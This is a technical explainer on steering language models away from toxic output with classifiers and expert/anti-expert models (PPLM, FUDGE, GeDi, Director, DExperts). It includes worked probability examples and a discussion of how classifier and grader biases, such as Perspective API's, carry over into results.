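# Steering language models with classifiers and expert models, and the errors they pass on

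## How a language model chooses words, and where a second model can step in

A language model is a program that continues text. Steering, also called controlled or guided decoding, is a way to keep the model from producing unsafe text while it writes. A second model, called the guiding model, runs alongside the one doing the writing, called the base model, and raises or lowers the chance of each possible next word. The base model's weights (the numbers it acquired in training) don't change. Developers usually train the guiding model on examples that people have marked as acceptable or unacceptable, so mistakes in those marks, or in what the guiding model learned from them, can end up in the finished text. The central question about these methods is therefore how much safer or fairer a steered model can be than the classifier or labelled data that steers it.

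### From scores to words

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model takes the prefix, meaning the prompt together with everything generated so far, and computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. That raw score is the token's logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

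P(token i) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and starts again. The random draw is called sampling, and it is the reason the same prompt can lead to different continuations.

Suppose the prefix is "My new neighbour is" and the vocabulary holds only three tokens.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Logit after steering | Probability after steering |
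|---|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | 2.0 | 66.5% | 2.0 | 84.4% |
| stupid | 1.0 | 24.5% | −1.0 | 4.2% |
| tall | 0.0 | 9.0% | 0.0 | 11.4% |

Here the guiding model subtracts 2 from the logit of "stupid" and leaves the other two unchanged. The chance of an insult falls from about 25% to about 4%, and the other tokens gain the freed probability in proportion to their existing probabilities. The operator can scale the correction with a multiplier called the steering strength. Doubling it raises the correction to 4 and lowers the probability of "stupid" to 0.6%. That probability never reaches zero, however large the correction, because e raised to any power is positive.

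Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, most of them implausible at any given point, so most experiments remove the unlikely ones before sampling. A common rule, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to some share, often 90%. In the unsteered example, that set is "friendly" and "stupid", so the harmless "tall" is removed. *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) makes the cut using the base model's own probabilities and applies the guiding correction afterwards, so steering can reorder the remaining tokens but cannot bring back one that was removed.

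### Retraining, steering and filtering

Besides steering, there are two other ways to reduce unsafe output. One is to retrain the model. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS*, continued training GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on web documents with low toxicity scores. At DeepMind, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained new models from scratch on web text after removing every document above a chosen toxicity score. Training each model took about five days on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips, and a developer who changes the definition of unsafe text has to repeat that training.

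The other alternative is to let the model write normally and check the finished text. Welbl and colleagues also tested this, using a program that generated up to four continuations and returned the first one that a classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring of the four if none passed. Many deployed systems instead block an answer that fails the check. A filter has the advantage of judging a complete text, but it can only accept or reject that text.

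Steering acts when the model picks each token. Its crudest form is a blocklist. Gehman and colleagues tried this by setting the probability of every word on a list of slurs and swearwords to zero. But a fixed list ignores the prefix. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that begins "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The worrying next word is "her", which is too common to ban. A guiding model receives the whole prefix as input, so it can lower the probability of "her" in this sentence and leave it unchanged in another.

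Steering with a second model was attractive in large part because it cost less than retraining. Liu and colleagues argued that retraining was moving out of reach for most researchers as models grew to 175 billion parameters and beyond, whereas the guiding models could be small. Users can also adjust the strength of the steering without any training, since it is one number in a formula. Some methods need only the base model's output probabilities. Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, without access to its weights, through a commercial interface that returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Steering does require extra computation for every token, and it depends on the guiding model being right.

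### Classifiers and their blind spots

The guiding model is often a classifier, a program that gives a text a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to belong to a category such as "toxic". To turn the score into a yes or no, someone has to choose a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a harmless joke that scores 0.6 is a false positive and a threat that scores 0.3 is a false negative. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would catch the threat but also flag more harmless text. Steering can work without a threshold because the score itself can feed into the logits, but errors in the score still affect the output. An inflated score pushes the base model away from harmless words, by an amount that depends on the steering strength.

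The score measures how certain the classifier is that a text is toxic, so a text at 0.7 is not necessarily more toxic than one at 0.5, as Welbl and colleagues point out.

A classifier's blind spots are kinds of text on which it errs systematically, in either direction. They matter more for steering than errors scattered more or less at random, because a guiding model with a blind spot pushes the language model the same way every time the topic comes up.

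The best-known example comes from Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service run by Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google. In Jigsaw's own early evaluations, the service scored "I am a gay man" as toxic merely because it named an identity (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*). *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) gives an example of the opposite error, "Boys are better at math than girls, it's just a fact". The sentence contains no rude word, and Perspective scored it at 24.6%, well under the usual threshold. Piedras and colleagues wrote their test sentences to exploit the service's weaknesses, kept most of them only after checking that they scored below 0.5, and supplied the human ratings themselves. Their collection therefore shows that such misses exist, but not how common they are.

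### The comments behind the classifiers

Much of the research on steering away from toxicity draws on two collections of online comments that Jigsaw had crowd workers label. For the earlier one, 5,000 workers rated comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The version distributed by TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has 159,571 comments for training and 63,978 for testing. Its labels are yes or no, decided by a majority of the annotators.

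The larger collection, Civil Comments, comes from the Civil Comments plug-in, which about 50 English-language news sites used for reader comments between 2015 and 2017. When the company closed, it left its archive open to researchers, and Jigsaw added labels to about 1.8 million comments. Ten annotators rated each comment, and more than 100 rated some of them, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023). The label is the fraction of annotators who found the comment toxic, so it preserves disagreement that a majority vote would hide. When a comment was a reply, annotators could not see the comment it answered, according to TensorFlow's description of the data.

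Researchers then have to decide how to turn the fractions into labels. Liu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators said so and as non-toxic only if none did. They left out comments that only a minority called toxic, so a guiding model trained this way gets no examples of those disputed cases.

Civil Comments also helps to explain the "gay man" error. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes the collection, including 450,000 comments that annotators labeled for the identities they mention. Across the whole collection, 8% of comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those mentioning homosexuality. The annotators may have made no mistakes, since people online do attack gay users more than most. Even if the labels are all correct, a classifier that relies on the simplest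 pattern in such data can learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity, although about 72% of the comments on the subject were harmless. Jigsaw later added harmless examples to its training data, and Borkan and colleagues found that this reduced the error in short comments but didn't remove it.

### The grader and the measures

To find out whether steering works, a person or program, called the grader, has to judge the steered text. For years the grader was nearly always Perspective API, which gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the service, which launched in 2017. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active until December 31, 2026, but Jigsaw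 will take no new requests for access after February of that year and will not help users move to a replacement. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to repeat the measurements behind most of the early results.

Researchers disagree about whether the score is a probability of toxicity. Gehman and colleagues treated it as one on the grounds that Jigsaw had calibrated the model, and Welbl and colleagues also treated it as one. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of texts of which half were toxic, a proportion found in no real corpus. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity in that set, then by Bayes' rule it means only about 44% in a collection like Civil Comments, where 8% is toxic. It is still reasonable to use the scores to compare two models on the same prompts, but reading them as a rate of harm in the world is much less reliable.

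The standard test built on Perspective is RealToxicityPrompts, the collection that gave the paper by Gehman and colleagues its name. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half serves as the prompt. The model under test writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens each, Perspective scores them all, and two measures come out:

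- Average maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. It describes how bad the worst case tends to be.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. It describes how often a bad case turns up at all.

Unsteered GPT-2 had an average maximum toxicity of 0.51 on the non-toxic prompts and a toxicity probability of 48%. The second figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, so it doesn't mean that half of all continuations were toxic. If every continuation had the same independent risk, a risk of 2.6% would be enough to produce it. Prompts differ in risk, so the true average per continuation would be somewhat higher. Both measures are designed to detect rare failures, so a large drop in either can correspond to a modest change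 in what a typical user would read.

Perspective's scores also change over time. Jigsaw retrained the model without assigning version numbers, and Hartmann and colleagues cite a later rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts that moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic. Results from different years are comparable only if someone rescored all the texts at the same time.

A more serious problem is that the guiding model and the grader may share faults. Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective labelled the data, filtered the training text and then graded the results, so its errors were rewarded instead of caught. They include DExperts, Liu and colleagues' method, among those trained on Perspective's scores. This seems to be a mistake, since Liu and colleagues describe using human labels from Civil Comments. But a weaker form of the problem remains, because the people who labelled Civil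 Comments followed the same rating guidelines that Jigsaw published for Perspective, so the guide and the grader still share a definition of toxicity.

Low toxicity is also trivially easy to achieve with gibberish, and for this reason most papers report perplexity as well. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens it is

exp( −(1/n) Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₍<t₎) )

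where P(xₜ | x₍<t₎) is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 in 25 would have a perplexity of 25. Liu and colleagues scored all continuations with GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of the model they were steering, and unsteered GPT-2 came out at 25.45. Lower values generally indicate more fluent text, although dull and repetitive text can do well too, and perplexity has no bearing on whether a sentence is true or answers the question.

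These measures date from a period when researchers aimed to stop GPT-2 and similar models from continuing web text in a toxic way. Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly aims to prevent harmful answers from models trained to follow instructions. A harmful answer, such as directions for building a weapon, can be polite, so newer classifiers such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take a written policy as part of their input. Hartmann and colleagues observe that this lets whoever writes the policy define harm.

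## Steering with a classifier

In the example of the new neighbour, the correction of 2 to the logit of "stupid" was arbitrary. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new information, gives a way to calculate the correction from a classifier's score. PPLM, FUDGE, GeDi and Director, four designs published between 2019 and 2022, build on this rule. They differ mainly in how they score unfinished text.

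### The rule behind the methods

Let a stand for the wanted attribute, for instance "the finished text is clean". The base model supplies P(xₜ | x₍<t₎), the probability of token xₜ after the prefix x₍<t₎. The operator wants the probability of that token among texts that turn out clean. By Bayes' rule, this is

P(xₜ | x₍<t₎, a) = P(xₜ | x₍<t₎) · P(a | x₍≤t₎) / P(a | x₍<t₎)

where x₍≤t₎ is the prefix with the candidate token added. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so a program can leave it out and rescale the results until they add up to 1. That leaves a product of two factors, one from the base model and one from the classifier. Most methods raise the classifier's factor to a power:

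Q(xₜ) ∝ P(xₜ | x₍<t₎) · P(a | x₍≤t₎)^ω

Q is the steered distribution, ∝ means "is proportional to", and ω is the steering strength. At ω = 0, Q is the base model's distribution. At ω = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, and above 1 the classifier has more weight than in Bayes' rule. The formula adds ω · log P(a | x₍≤t₎) to each token's logit. At ω = 1, subtracting 2 from the logit of "stupid" therefore corresponds to a classifier that rates the sentence with "stupid" about 14% as likely to be clean as the other two.

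Rejection sampling is a slower way to get the distribution that the rule gives at ω = 1, and it makes the meaning of that distribution clearer. The base model writes complete drafts, and each draft is kept with a probability equal to its clean score. Yang and Klein (2021) note in *FUDGE* that this can be very inefficient. Most drafts are wasted when the wanted attribute is rare, as with a line of verse that has to rhyme. When the goal is to avoid toxicity, most drafts are usually clean already, so with a perfect classifier and ω = 1, steering would offer little advantage over discarding a few drafts.

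In practice, the classifiers are imperfect and the strengths used vary widely. Yang and Klein kept ω at 1 in their verse experiment because a higher value departs from Bayes' rule. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) set it to 30 in *GeDi*. At any strength, the formula uses the classifier's number as if it were correct. Perspective's score of 24.6% for the sentence about boys and maths corresponds to a clean score of about 75%, so steering with a model that made the same error would keep most of that sentence's probability at ω = 1.

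### Unfinished sentences and large vocabularies

The attribute belongs to the finished text, but during writing the classifier only has the beginning. "I could kill" may continue with "for a coffee" or with "him". The correct score for such a fragment is the probability that the base model will finish it as a clean text, which later work calls the value function. A classifier trained on complete comments doesn't estimate this. Its score for "I could kill" may only reflect how often "kill" occurs in toxic comments. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn that scores for partial texts can even be arbitrary when a model has trained only on full ones, because the training loss doesn't constrain them.

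Some rules avoid the difficulty because a violation is visible as soon as it occurs. For example, a program can enforce a ban on swearwords by checking one word at a time. Yang and Klein call such rules "prefix-checkable" and observe that topic and formality are not. Toxicity mostly isn't either, as the earlier example of "he grabbed her" showed.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. An ordinary classifier returns one score per text. To compare candidate tokens, the program has to append each candidate to the prefix and run the classifier on the result, so a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens requires 20,000 passes for each token the base model adds. Classifiers such as BERT, which process a text in both directions, need even more computation because a new last token changes their internal results for every earlier position. For these classifiers, Krause and colleagues put the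 number of passes at t × |V|, where t is the length of the text so far and |V| is the size of the vocabulary.

### PPLM: changing the hidden states

*Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM; Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) uses the classifier to adjust the base model's internal state. This shifts the probabilities of all tokens together, so the classifier doesn't have to score every candidate in a large vocabulary one by one.

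A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, stores intermediate results for every token it has processed. These stored results, called key-value pairs, are the only route by which earlier text affects later predictions. Call them H. At each step PPLM does the following:

1. The base model runs forward, and the classifier computes the log-probability of the wanted attribute.
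2. A backward pass computes the gradient, meaning the direction in which a small change to H would raise that log-probability fastest.
3. The program adds a small step in that direction to H, and repeats the calculation 3 to 10 times.
4. The base model runs forward again with the altered H, and the program samples a token from the new probabilities.

The update in the third step is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, with g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

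where ΔH is the total change so far, α the step size and γ an exponent that controls how far the formula evens out large and small gradients.

Used alone, this procedure soon produces nonsense, because the classifier gives excellent scores to some internal states that don't correspond to any sensible text. Dathathri and colleagues added two restraints. The first penalizes the KL divergence, a measure of how far the altered distribution has moved from the original. The second blends the two distributions using a weighted geometric mean, with 80% to 95% of the weight on the altered one.

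Dathathri and colleagues used tiny classifiers. For topics, they used a list of words with no trained parameters. For sentiment and toxicity, they used a single layer that takes as input the average of the base model's internal representations across the text. This layer had roughly a thousand parameters per attribute, compared with 345 million in the version of GPT-2 they steered. Averaging lets the classifier score text of any length, including a fragment, but it was trained on whole sentences, and the steering optimises only the next token. PPLM therefore pushes towards whatever makes the current fragment score well, without really predicting how the sentence will end.

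In the sentiment experiment, human raters found the requested sentiment in 19.3% of unsteered texts and 39.6% of texts produced with gradient steering alone. Generating several unsteered texts and keeping the one with the best classifier score did about as well, at 41.5%, and combining the two methods reached 73.7%. So the classifier was about as useful here for judging complete texts as for steering from fragments. Selection also preserved fluency, which raters scored at 3.54 out of 5 for unsteered texts, 3.65 with selection alone and 2.79 with gradient steering alone. For topics, however, selection raised the share of on-topic texts only from 11.1% to 15.8%, compared with 46.9% for gradient steering, presumably because a model that rarely mentions a topic produces few on-topic drafts to select from.

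### FUDGE: predicting how the text will end

Yang and Klein went back to the product in Bayes' rule and trained a classifier to estimate the probability it requires. Their method, FUDGE ("future discriminators for generation"), is trained on finished texts with a yes-or-no label. Every prefix of a text becomes a separate example with the label of the whole text. A toxic comment of twelve tokens yields twelve examples marked toxic, including the prefix "I think" if the comment starts that way.

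These apparent labelling errors average out. "I think" also begins many harmless comments, so a classifier that minimises its error over all of them will score the fragment near the overall rate of toxicity. As a comment gets longer, fewer harmless texts share its beginning, and the score moves away from that rate. The output estimates how the text will turn out, and the program can multiply it directly by the base model's probability.

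In one of Yang and Klein's tests, GPT-2 had to complete a couplet from a Shakespeare sonnet with a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables, "clear" would have rhymed but left the line two syllables short. FUDGE generated "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable. A rule-based checker accepted 44% of FUDGE's lines and none of PPLM's. Yang and Klein suspect that the base model's last layer, which PPLM's classifiers use as input, holds little usable information about metre and rhyme, so the gap may be due as much to that input as to PPLM's lack of lookahead. In a test of topic control, which PPLM does reasonably well, raters judged 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's.

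FUDGE's classifier still scores one text at a time, so Yang and Klein limited the computation by using small networks and scoring only the 200 tokens that the base model ranked highest. The method needs access only to the base model's output logits, provided that the classifier and the base model divide text into the same tokens. An operator can also combine several classifiers by adding their log-probabilities, which assumes that the attributes are independent of one another given the prefix.

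The source of the classifier's training texts matters because Bayes' rule calls for the probability that the *base model* will finish cleanly. For the couplets, Yang and Klein trained on 10 million texts generated by the same GPT-2 they steered, so the match was close. A toxicity classifier trained on Wikipedia or news comments instead estimates how often people in those comment sections finished cleanly. If commenters often followed "Muslims are" with an insult and the base model rarely would, the classifier wrongly lowers the probability of "are", even if its training labels are accurate.

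### GeDi: two predictions for every token

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a language model gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary in one pass. Krause and colleagues at Salesforce used this to turn a language model into a classifier. Their guiding model is a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, trained on texts that each begin with a code for their class, such as "clean" or "toxic". During steering, it runs twice on the same prefix, once with each code. Comparing the two runs shows how much more likely each candidate token is in clean text than in toxic text.

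Let C be the probability that the guiding model assigns to the whole text so far under the code "clean", which is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, and let D be the same product under "toxic". If p is the prior probability of clean text, the posterior (the probability after taking the text into account) is

P(clean | x₍≤t₎) = p·C / (p·C + (1 − p)·D)

The products for the earlier tokens are already known from previous steps, so only the factor for the newest token has to be added. The steered distribution then follows from the general formula, with this posterior as the classifier's factor:

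Q(xₜ) ∝ P(xₜ | x₍<t₎) · P(clean | x₍≤t₎)^ω

Suppose only two tokens are possible, the base model gives each a probability of 0.5, the priors are equal, and the earlier tokens are equally likely under both codes.

| Token | Base model | Under "clean" | Under "toxic" | Clean posterior | Steered, ω = 1 | Steered, ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

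The posterior for A is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08) = 0.20, and for B it is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75. At ω = 1, multiplying the posteriors by the base probabilities gives 0.10 and 0.375, and dividing each by their sum gives A a probability of 0.21. At ω = 2, the posteriors are squared to 0.04 and 0.5625, and A's probability drops to 0.07.

This result depends heavily on the priors. With a prior of 90% clean, the posteriors rise to 0.69 and 0.96, and at ω = 1 token A keeps a probability of 0.42. With a prior of 10% clean, it keeps only 0.10. Earlier words have the same effect as the prior because their probabilities also multiply into C and D. GeDi therefore steers more strongly the more toxic the text already looks. Krause and colleagues trained on equal numbers of toxic and clean comments, which builds in a prior for toxicity much higher than its rate in real comment sections.

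**Length normalisation.** Over a long text the products run to extremes. If every token is just 5% more likely under "clean", then after 100 tokens C is about 130 times D and the posterior exceeds 99%. Almost any next token would then leave it near 1, and the guidance would disappear. Krause and colleagues therefore replaced C and D with their powers:

P(clean | x₍≤t₎) = p·C^(s/t) / (p·C^(s/t) + (1 − p)·D^(s/t))

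where t is the number of tokens so far and s is a scale that the guiding model learns in training. They report that this made texts of varying length more reliable. It also weakens the effect of any single token, which helps to explain why ω could be as high as 30. With s = 1 and twenty tokens of text, the posteriors for A and B move to 0.48 and 0.51, and even at ω = 30 token A keeps a probability of about 0.13. Without normalisation, ω = 30 would have reduced it to practically zero.

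**The token filter.** After reweighting, GeDi removes some tokens by setting their probability to zero. It keeps every token whose posterior exceeds a threshold τ, usually 0.8. It also keeps the tokens with the highest posteriors, adding them in order until their steered probabilities total at least ρ, usually 0.2. In the two-token example at ω = 1, neither posterior exceeds 0.8, and B alone covers the required 0.2, so the filter removes A. Krause and colleagues describe the reweighting and the filter as heuristics that worked well and that others could probably improve on.

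**Training.** A language model that learns only to predict tokens tends to be a mediocre classifier. Krause and colleagues mixed two objectives,

L = λ·L(gen) + (1 − λ)·L(class)

L(gen) is the usual language-modelling loss, the average of −log P(xₜ | x₍<t₎, c) over the tokens of a text with its correct code c. L(class) is −log P(c | x) for the complete text x, calculated with the length-normalised posterior. At λ = 1 the guide learns only to predict text. Lowering λ made it classify better but predict tokens less well. When the guide steered generation towards news topics, a separate classifier found the intended topic in 61% of texts at λ = 1 and in 74% at λ = 0.8.

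GeDi relies on the contrast between two predictions, so whatever the two classes have in common cancels out. Krause and colleagues trained a guide on film reviews and used it to steer a larger GPT-2 that was continuing passages from novels. When the guide wrote positive text by itself, raters thought 61% of the results resembled film reviews. When it steered the larger model instead, they thought 2% did.

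The contrast also lets GeDi score unfinished text in a principled way, at least in its plain form. The probability that a language model assigns to a prefix already sums over every possible continuation, so with λ = 1 and no length normalisation, the posterior is a proper estimate of the class of the whole comment. As with FUDGE, this estimate assumes that commenters write the rest of the text, rather than the model being steered. Length normalisation and the classification loss, which applies only to complete texts, move the score away from this estimate.

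Krause and colleagues ran into this difficulty when their toxicity guide at first produced very short texts that broke off mid-sentence. They suggest that the guide could not assign a high probability to "clean" until a text was over, so ending early was the surest way to a good score. They fixed this with a bias of 2 in favour of "clean", equivalent to a prior of about 88%. That raised all the posteriors, so they also had to raise τ from 0.8 to 0.97 to keep the filter from letting toxic text through. They chose the bias and the new τ by trial and error, which included judging samples by eye.

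### Director: both jobs in one network

GeDi still requires a second language model in memory. At Meta and the Canadian research institute Mila, Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, put both functions into a single network. One transformer processes the prefix, and two output layers, called heads, use the result. The language head gives the usual probabilities for the next token. The classifier head also has one output per vocabulary item, but each is a separate yes-or-no probability that the text would belong to the wanted class if that token came next. The combination has the familiar form

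Q(xₜ) ∝ P(xₜ | x₍<t₎) · P(a | x₍≤t₎)^γ

with γ as the steering strength. Because the classifier head scores the whole vocabulary at once, the extra work per token is about that of a second output layer. The price is a shallower judgement of each candidate. FUDGE runs the candidate through the classifier together with the prefix, whereas in Director a candidate is only a row of numbers in the last layer, which the network compares with its summary of the prefix.

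Training alternates between ordinary text for the language head and labelled text for the classifier head, with a joint loss of L(language) + γ·L(class). The classifier's strength, γ, can differ between training and generation, and in the best safety model it was 0.2 during training and 5 during generation. So that the classifier could score unfinished text, Arora and colleagues copied each comment's label to all its tokens, as FUDGE does. They used finer labels when these were available. In an experiment on repetitive writing, for example, a program marked exactly which tokens belonged to a repeated phrase.

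Unlike a conventional classifier, a vocabulary-wide classifier has outputs that the training labels leave unconstrained. Each position in a labelled comment contains only one token, so the label trains only that token's output out of tens of thousands, and the rest can drift to any value. Arora and colleagues pulled all the other outputs towards 0.5, the neutral value, which improved results on most of their tasks.

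Director also fits the definition of steering only loosely, since both losses change the shared network. This made the language head slightly worse at predicting text. Arora and colleagues also tested a version that trained only the classifier head and left the original network unchanged. It was clearly weaker on safety, though nearly as good at avoiding contradictions. A single layer apparently couldn't extract enough information about toxicity from an unchanged model, at least one with 400 million parameters.

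### What survives in the methods of 2025 and 2026

Nobody today would choose these four systems as they stand, and the models they steered are obsolete, but several of their parts are still in use. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, lists classifier-guided decoding as a current category and includes a method that computes a toxicity score for each token in its context. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) uses the Bayes product almost unchanged, but takes the guiding factor from a hidden Markov model, a much simpler sequence model that approximates the base model. Because this model is simple, the method can calculate the probability that the entire continuation will have the attribute, instead of training a network to estimate it. The classifier has to be simple too, since with an arbitrary neural network the calculation would again require generating every possible ending.

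Autoregressive reward models, like GeDi, use a language model as the scorer. A reward model scores answers and usually learns from pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. In an autoregressive reward model, an answer's reward is the sum of the log-probabilities that a second language model gives its tokens. One pass through that model therefore scores all candidate next tokens, as in GeDi, but the model relies on preference pairs instead of two class codes. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) both build on this approach. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies it to models that also take images, and contrasts it with older methods that wrote out a complete answer for each candidate before scoring it. Like Director, Rashid and colleagues' own system, FaRMA, scores the whole vocabulary in a single call, but it keeps the reward model separate,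 so the base model stays unchanged.

Researchers disagree about how to train scores for prefixes. Rashid and colleagues criticise the practice of copying a complete answer's label to all its prefixes. In their counterexample, the best of four answers starts with the same words as the two worst. In the training data, the best answer beats the second-best, and the second-best beats the two worst. The shared opening therefore loses two of its three comparisons, so the model learns to avoid the only opening that leads to the best answer.

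They also object to the average over the base model's continuations, the quantity that Bayes' rule requires. Suppose one opening leads with equal chances to an answer worth 6 or an answer worth −6, while another always leads to an answer worth 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so averaging favours the second opening, although the first can lead to the best answer. FaRMA instead trains each prefix's score towards that of its best possible continuation. This is sensible if the steering reliably finds the good continuation at every later step. If it doesn't, half the answers after the first opening will be the bad one. The average looks safer when that answer is dangerous.

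Later work has kept PPLM's small classifier on the base model's hidden states more than its gradient updates. *SafeSteer* (2026), a defence for models that process both images and text, uses a simple logistic regression to score candidate tokens for harm from their hidden states, then makes the safer ones more likely. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) apply a three-layer classifier to the hidden states. Like FUDGE, it predicts a property of the finished text, in this case whether the answer will be safe. They tested it on instruction-following models including Llama 3.1 8B.

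Several recent methods also use the score differently, multiplying the base probability by e^(λV), where V is the predicted probability of a safe answer and λ is the steering strength. For the two tokens above, with V at 0.20 and 0.75 and λ = 1, token A's probability is 37%, compared with 21% under the Bayes product. Einbinder and colleagues instead use a threshold. Their program draws a candidate from the base model, accepts it if V is at or above the threshold, and otherwise tries the next. If every candidate in the batch fails, it picks the one with the highest V. A threshold of 0.5 would eliminate token A, and a threshold of 0.1 would leave both tokens at their original 50%.

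Einbinder and colleagues used Llama 3.1 instead of crowd workers to label each training answer as safe or unsafe. The same model later judged the steered answers, so the classifier and the judge again share the same kinds of mistakes.

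## Steering with expert and anti-expert language models

GeDi compares two predictions for each candidate token and turns the comparison into a classifier score. DExperts (Liu et al., 2021) uses two small language models, an expert trained on desirable text and an anti-expert trained on undesirable text. It subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the expert's and adds the difference directly to the base model's logits, without computing a classifier score.

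### The DExperts formula

All three models process the same prefix, and each computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary. With z for the base model's logits, z⁺ for the expert's and z⁻ for the anti-expert's, the steered distribution is

P̃(xₜ | x₍<t₎) = softmax( z + α(z⁺ − z⁻) )

where α is the steering strength. Liu and colleagues used 2.0 for toxicity and 3.2 for sentiment. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the same formula can be written as

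P̃(xₜ | x₍<t₎) ∝ P(xₜ | x₍<t₎) · ( P⁺(xₜ | x₍<t₎) / P⁻(xₜ | x₍<t₎) )^α

If the expert gives a token three times the probability the anti-expert does, the token's weight is multiplied by 3 at α = 1 and by 9 at α = 2.

Here is an example with two tokens, where A is the one typical of toxic text.

| Token | Base logit | Expert logit | Anti-expert logit | Unsteered | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
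| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.993 |

The expert's logit minus the anti-expert's is −2 for token A and +1 for token B. At α = 0.5, A's logit drops from 2.0 to 1.0 and B's rises from 1.0 to 1.5, which makes B the more likely token. At α = 2, the logits are −2 and 3, and A's probability is close to zero.

A negative α swaps the roles of the expert and anti-expert. In a small rewriting experiment with sentiment experts, Liu and colleagues set α to −3.5, which changed "Oatmilk is tasty and good for the environment" to "Oatmilk is toxic and bad for the environment". They warn that anyone could use the method to generate hateful text in the same way.

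Cutting the vocabulary to the base model's nucleus before applying the correction matters more here than in ordinary sampling, because the correction is a ratio, and a ratio of two tiny probabilities can be enormous by accident. Suppose the base model and the expert both give a nonsensical token a probability of 0.00001, and the anti-expert gives it a thousandth of that. Neither small model's estimate is reliable for such a rare case, but their ratio is 1,000. At α = 2, the correction multiplies the token's weight by a million, to 10, while all the sensible tokens together have a weight of about 1 if their ratios are near 1. Without the cut, the program would choose the nonsensical token about ten times out of eleven.

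The cut also limits steering. With a 90% nucleus, if the base model gives a token a probability of 90% or more, that token is the only one left. The model will then write it whatever the value of α, even if it is a slur.

### Training the two experts

Liu and colleagues took GPT-2 in three sizes, with 124, 355 and 774 million parameters, and continued training each on Civil Comments for one pass. Under their labelling rule, the anti-expert was trained on about 160,000 toxic comments (10 million tokens) and the expert on about 1.4 million non-toxic comments (92 million tokens). Training the largest pair took about 16 hours on one graphics processor. They report that training on only about 650 toxic comments, which took three minutes, reduced toxicity roughly as much as GeDi did. A developer could therefore build an anti-expert for a new kind of harm from a few hundred examples, although it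 would presumably miss forms of the harm unlike those examples.

The expert serves mainly as a comparison for the anti-expert. Liu and colleagues doubt that any language model can be free of social bias, and they trained both models on comments from the same source so that the two would differ mainly in toxicity. As in GeDi, whatever the models have in common cancels out.

They also tried the method without an expert, putting the base model's own logits in its place:

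P̃(xₜ | x₍<t₎) = softmax( (1 + α)z − αz⁻ )

This variant needs no examples of acceptable text. In the two-token example it is much weaker, leaving A at 0.62 for α = 0.5 and 0.27 for α = 2. It also produced less fluent and less varied text than the full method. Liu and colleagues think this is probably because the base model and the anti-expert make a less effective contrast. The base model was trained on web pages and the anti-expert on comments, so part of the difference between them is unrelated to toxicity. The formula may also contribute, because at α = 2 it triples the base model's logits. When the anti-expert gives two tokens equal probability, the token that was already more likely becomes much more likely relative to the other.

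### The expert ratio is a classifier's odds

DExperts contains no classifier, at least on the face of it. But two language models trained on two classes of text always define one. A classifier's verdict can be written as odds, the probability that a text is clean divided by the probability that it is toxic. By Bayes' rule, a new token changes the odds like this:

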